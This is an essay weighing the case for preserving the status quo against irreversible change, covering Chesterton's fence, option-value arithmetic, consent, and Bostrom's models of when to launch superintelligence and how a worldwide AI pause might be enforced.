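Someone can think the present state of the world is mediocre and still refuse to gamble with it. She may not understand how it works, she may be unable to restore it, and most of the people who would bear the risk have not agreed to it. These practical reasons support a strong presumption against large changes, and they would apply equally to a visitor in charge of a world she didn't love.

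### Knowledge nobody can state

Edmund Burke, in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), argued that each person's stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". An institution that has lasted for centuries may embody many small corrections by people who never wrote down what they were correcting. G. K. Chesterton turned this into a rule in *The Thing* (1929). A reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. Chesterton would consider letting him remove it only after he could explain what it was for.

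The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives an example of such knowledge in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon spend several days scraping, grating, washing and resting bitter cassava before they eat it. Boiling is much quicker and prevents immediate sickness, but it leaves enough cyanide in the root to poison people over many years. A cook who only boiled the root would save hours of work and might never learn why she fell ill decades later. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa without the technique, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem there.

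This is a good reason to keep practices that many generations have tested, but much of the present state of the world has had no such test. Industrial society is young, and if Hanson is right, little now eliminates bad norms. Old practices may also suit conditions that no longer hold. And because people acquired this knowledge by trial and error, a civilization that stopped changing would stop acquiring it. Burke thought that a state needs some means of change to preserve itself. His argument supports changing one thing at a time and letting some places keep the old way in case the new one fails. It also counts against competition and cultural drift, which can remove old practices without anyone first having to explain what they were for.

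### What waiting is worth

Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose that an irreversible change, such as redesigning human minds, has a 60% chance of gaining 20 units over the present and a 40% chance of losing 40. Making the change now is worth

0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 40 = −4.

If waiting will show which outcome to expect, we can wait and make the change only if we expect a good outcome. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 20 = 12.

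Bostrom and Ord are right that uncertainty alone favors neither side. Waiting is better here because people can still make the change later but can't undo it. If they could undo a bad result with a loss of 5, trying the change at once would have an expected value of 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 5 = 10, and they would have little reason to wait.

The figure of 12 assumes that the present state will still be there when we have finished studying the question. Suppose instead that it has a probability q of collapsing in the meantime, at a cost of 50, and that making the change at once would have removed this danger. Waiting is then worth

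12(1 − q) − 50q = 12 − 62q,

which beats −4 as long as q is below about 0.26.

The limit also depends on how much we learn.

| What we learn by waiting | Value of waiting | Waiting is better than acting now if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| Which outcome to expect, for certain | 12 − 62q | 26% |
| A verdict that is right 80% of the time | 6.4 − 56.4q | 18% |
| Nothing | −50q | 8% |

Someone who learns nothing will never make the change, so the last row also gives the value of refusing it forever. If q is 15%, a permanent ban is worse than acting now, but waiting for good evidence is better than either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) proves a similar result for AI: if nobody does productive safety work in the time gained, a slower path only adds risk, because the world spends longer at dangerous levels of capability.

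Unlike the presumption of innocence, this presumption therefore depends on how long the present will last, which the persistence argument forecasts. Waiting helps only while we can still return to the choice. If the chance of collapse is 1% per century, q reaches 26% after about 3,000 years, which leaves plenty of time to think. If the chance is 1% per year, q reaches 26% after about 30 years.

The value of waiting also depends on what would replace the present. If the present drifted slowly into something equally good, instead of collapsing with a loss of 50, no value would be lost overall, and waiting would never be worth less than zero. So knowing that the present won't last is not enough to show that we should hurry.

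### Asking the people affected

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) adds the issue of consent. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, he imagines a taxi passenger travelling with two close relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would say no. But the driver at least asked, while a company or government could risk an irreversible change to the whole world without asking most of the people in it.

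In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He doesn't require unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. Majority consent would be a large improvement on none, but a majority can't consent on behalf of the people it outvotes, and nobody can ask future generations. *Democratising Risk* raises the related problem of how researchers who study human extinction can include the great variety of people's preferences and visions of the future.

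Nobody agreed to the status quo either. A child born into poverty didn't consent to it, and if change requires consent but continuation doesn't, she has to wait for other people's permission before her situation can change. Defenders can reply that people have built their lives around existing arrangements, so a sudden change would upset plans made in good faith. That is a fair reason to consult people alive today. It is much less relevant to the year 12,000, when nobody will have plans that date from now. It also doesn't count against changes that no one imposes, such as the spread of farming.

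### Safer to keep moving?

Caution may even require change. Bostrom argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that we should aim for a sustainable trajectory rather than a sustainable state. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stay on its launch pad or coast through space for a very long time, but it can't hover for long, so burning less fuel in mid-air may only make it fall.

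Suppose civilization has a 0.1% chance of destroying itself each year if it stays as it is. It could instead make a change that raises the risk to 1% a year for ten years, after which the risk would fall to 0.001% a year. Either way, its chance of surviving a century is about 90%. Its chance of surviving a thousand years is about 37% if it stays as it is and 90% if it changes.

So a person who cares only about avoiding disaster could favor a radical change, but she needs evidence that a safer condition exists and can be reached quickly. A rocket's engineers know how far away space is, but nobody knows how far civilization is from a safer condition. If the dangerous period lasted 100 years instead of ten, the chance of surviving it would be only 37%, no better than the chance of surviving a thousand years without the change.

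### Is anyone safe while we wait?

The status quo can be dangerous for people alive today even if civilization is secure. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when superintelligence should arrive if we consider only the interests of people alive now. He starts from the premise that "the baseline is not safe", since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else will eventually die too. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, and rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

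In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would give everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33%.

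A second model allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Let p be the risk of catastrophe today, r the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ the present yearly death rate (1/40), and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The launch date that gives living people the most expected years is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if this is negative. The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

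| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting is pointless in most of these cases if progress is very slow, and it soon becomes unnecessary if progress is fast. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch under the formula is when the remaining risk falls to about 19%. Another year of research would then lower the risk by about two percentage points, but ordinary deaths during that year would cancel the benefit.

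Some results depend heavily on how much people care about years far in the future. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch at once. If people value each later year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch at once.

Bostrom also suggests moving quickly until a complete system exists and then pausing briefly before deploying it, because researchers might learn much faster once they had such a system to examine. He doesn't present this as a policy recommendation, partly because governments might carry out a pause badly.

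### Whose survival?

Short delays come out best in the model mainly because it includes the deaths of individuals. The average person in it has a 26% chance of dying within 12 years, while a civilization with a 1% chance of collapse per century would take about 3,000 years to reach the same cumulative risk. The status quo has continued because new people have replaced those who died. Bostrom's patient is a poor analogy for civilization, which is not dying of old age, though it is a good one for each individual.

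How long the second model recommends waiting depends heavily on what it tries to maximize. Suppose the initial risk is 20%, research reduces it by 10% a year, and the only aim is for civilization to survive. If civilization otherwise has a 1% chance of collapse per century, it should wait about 51 years, until the risk has fallen to about 0.1%. With the same risk and research, Bostrom's model recommends waiting eight months. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) similarly found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept even more.

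Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, people's wishes about anything beyond their own well-being, and consent. Bostrom discusses people's concern for relatives, but argues that it roughly cancels out, since young people who have time to wait have ageing parents who don't. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit adds that people may want the world not to end, or to live in a world they understand. He also objects to the comparison with surgery, because a patient decides about her own operation, whereas here a planner would decide for everyone. Bostrom replies that analyzing the trade-offs doesn't settle who should decide. He also says he wouldn't endorse the narrow viewpoint as a complete ethical view, but thinks it is worth studying as part of a more plausible one.

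Other commenters question whether the model would be a good guide even for part of ethics. One points out that every earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to risk extinction for a slim chance of immortality. If ten generations had each accepted a 20% risk of extinction for a treatment that turned out not to work, humanity would have had an 11% chance of surviving all ten. Another commenter notes that the model compares long life with death but leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the machines.

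These objections count against using the model to set policy, but not against its basic point that people die while we wait. A defender of delay can respond by proposing to make the wait less deadly. Bostrom calculates that if we expected medicine to cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait for superintelligence would carry the same risk of death as a wait of less than ten years does now. He agrees that if people were safe both individually and collectively, a much slower pace would better serve those now alive.

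### Keeping the choice open

Some writers want to protect humanity's ability to choose its future, and care little whether the present state of affairs lasts. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity should first reduce the risk of permanent catastrophe to a low level, then hold a *long reflection*, a period for working out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. Humanity would try to bring about that future only after the reflection.

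MacAskill uses *viatopia* to mean a society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Unlike a utopia, it isn't meant to be the final goal. Its people might disagree about whether to redesign themselves or settle other planets, but they would face little risk of catastrophe and would have good ways of discussing such questions. Similarly, a student who doesn't know what career she wants can still look after her health and learn useful skills.

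In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Nate Soares considers how a small group should behave if it had to use powerful AI to prevent a catastrophe. He says it should end the immediate danger, then hand the larger questions to some healthy process that lets people's moral views develop. It shouldn't make its own opinions permanent, or even those of humanity today. To show why, he asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals 2,000 years ago.

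None of these proposals treats the status quo as the default. All three give special standing to a condition that we would still have to create. Ord's first step, for example, would change the world greatly, because today's civilization is not secure. All three also depend on people with more time and safety choosing better than we would, which seems likely but isn't certain. People who are free to choose their future could create enormous suffering, so someone who cares most about preventing torture might rather rule it out now than leave that choice to them. And over centuries of reflection, people's values could drift as they do in any culture, so their conclusions might reflect what they had come to care about by accident.

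Again, the harm from waiting depends on whose losses we count. Ord estimates that a year's delay would lose humanity only about one five-billionth of the galaxies it could ever reach. For someone who cares about filling the universe with good lives, a thousand years of reflection would therefore sacrifice almost nothing. But some 40 generations would live and die during that time, and if Bostrom is right about what superintelligence could do for medicine, many of those people might have lived far longer without the delay.

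### Who would enforce the wait?

A long reflection would fail if one country or company took an irreversible step before it was over. Suppose ten groups could take such a step, and each has a 0.1% chance of trying in any given year. If nobody stops them, the chance that a century passes without such a step is only about 37%. Competition would increase the pressure to act, and Bostrom thinks that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated effort could control the evolution that competition drives.

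His 2026 paper describes the resulting dilemma for an AI ban. To enforce a ban strictly worldwide, governments would need a powerful control apparatus, which might lead towards totalitarianism. If enforcement were weak, development could continue in secret programs or in the least cooperative countries. The reflection's guardians would also hold much the same power that lock-in requires, and could use it to impose the future they prefer.

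Less force might be enough if the groups themselves wanted to wait. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two rival states, each of which prefers to pause once the risk of catastrophe passes some threshold. If the risk is above both thresholds, both pause out of self-interest. In another scenario, one state would pause but the laggard would still prefer to race. Bostrom adds that a developer with a clear lead could use some of it for extra safety work without any treaty, but only until its rivals caught up.

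The Antarctic Treaty shows that countries can keep a question open for decades without a world police force. Since 1961, it has left several countries' territorial claims unresolved, banned military bases, and let its members inspect one another's stations. But nobody has yet had much to gain by breaking it. A country that expected superintelligence to cure its citizens' diseases or make it invincible would have a far stronger reason to cheat.

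Even a successful pause could be hard to end. Bostrom compares the problem to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Each generation's leaders might likewise find a reason to leave the irreversible choice to the next, so a pause meant to keep options open would end up closing most of them. Countries could guard against this by making the pause expire unless they voted to renew it. The burden of proof would then fall on those who wanted to keep waiting, but the rule would work only if the people enforcing the pause were willing to give up their powers.
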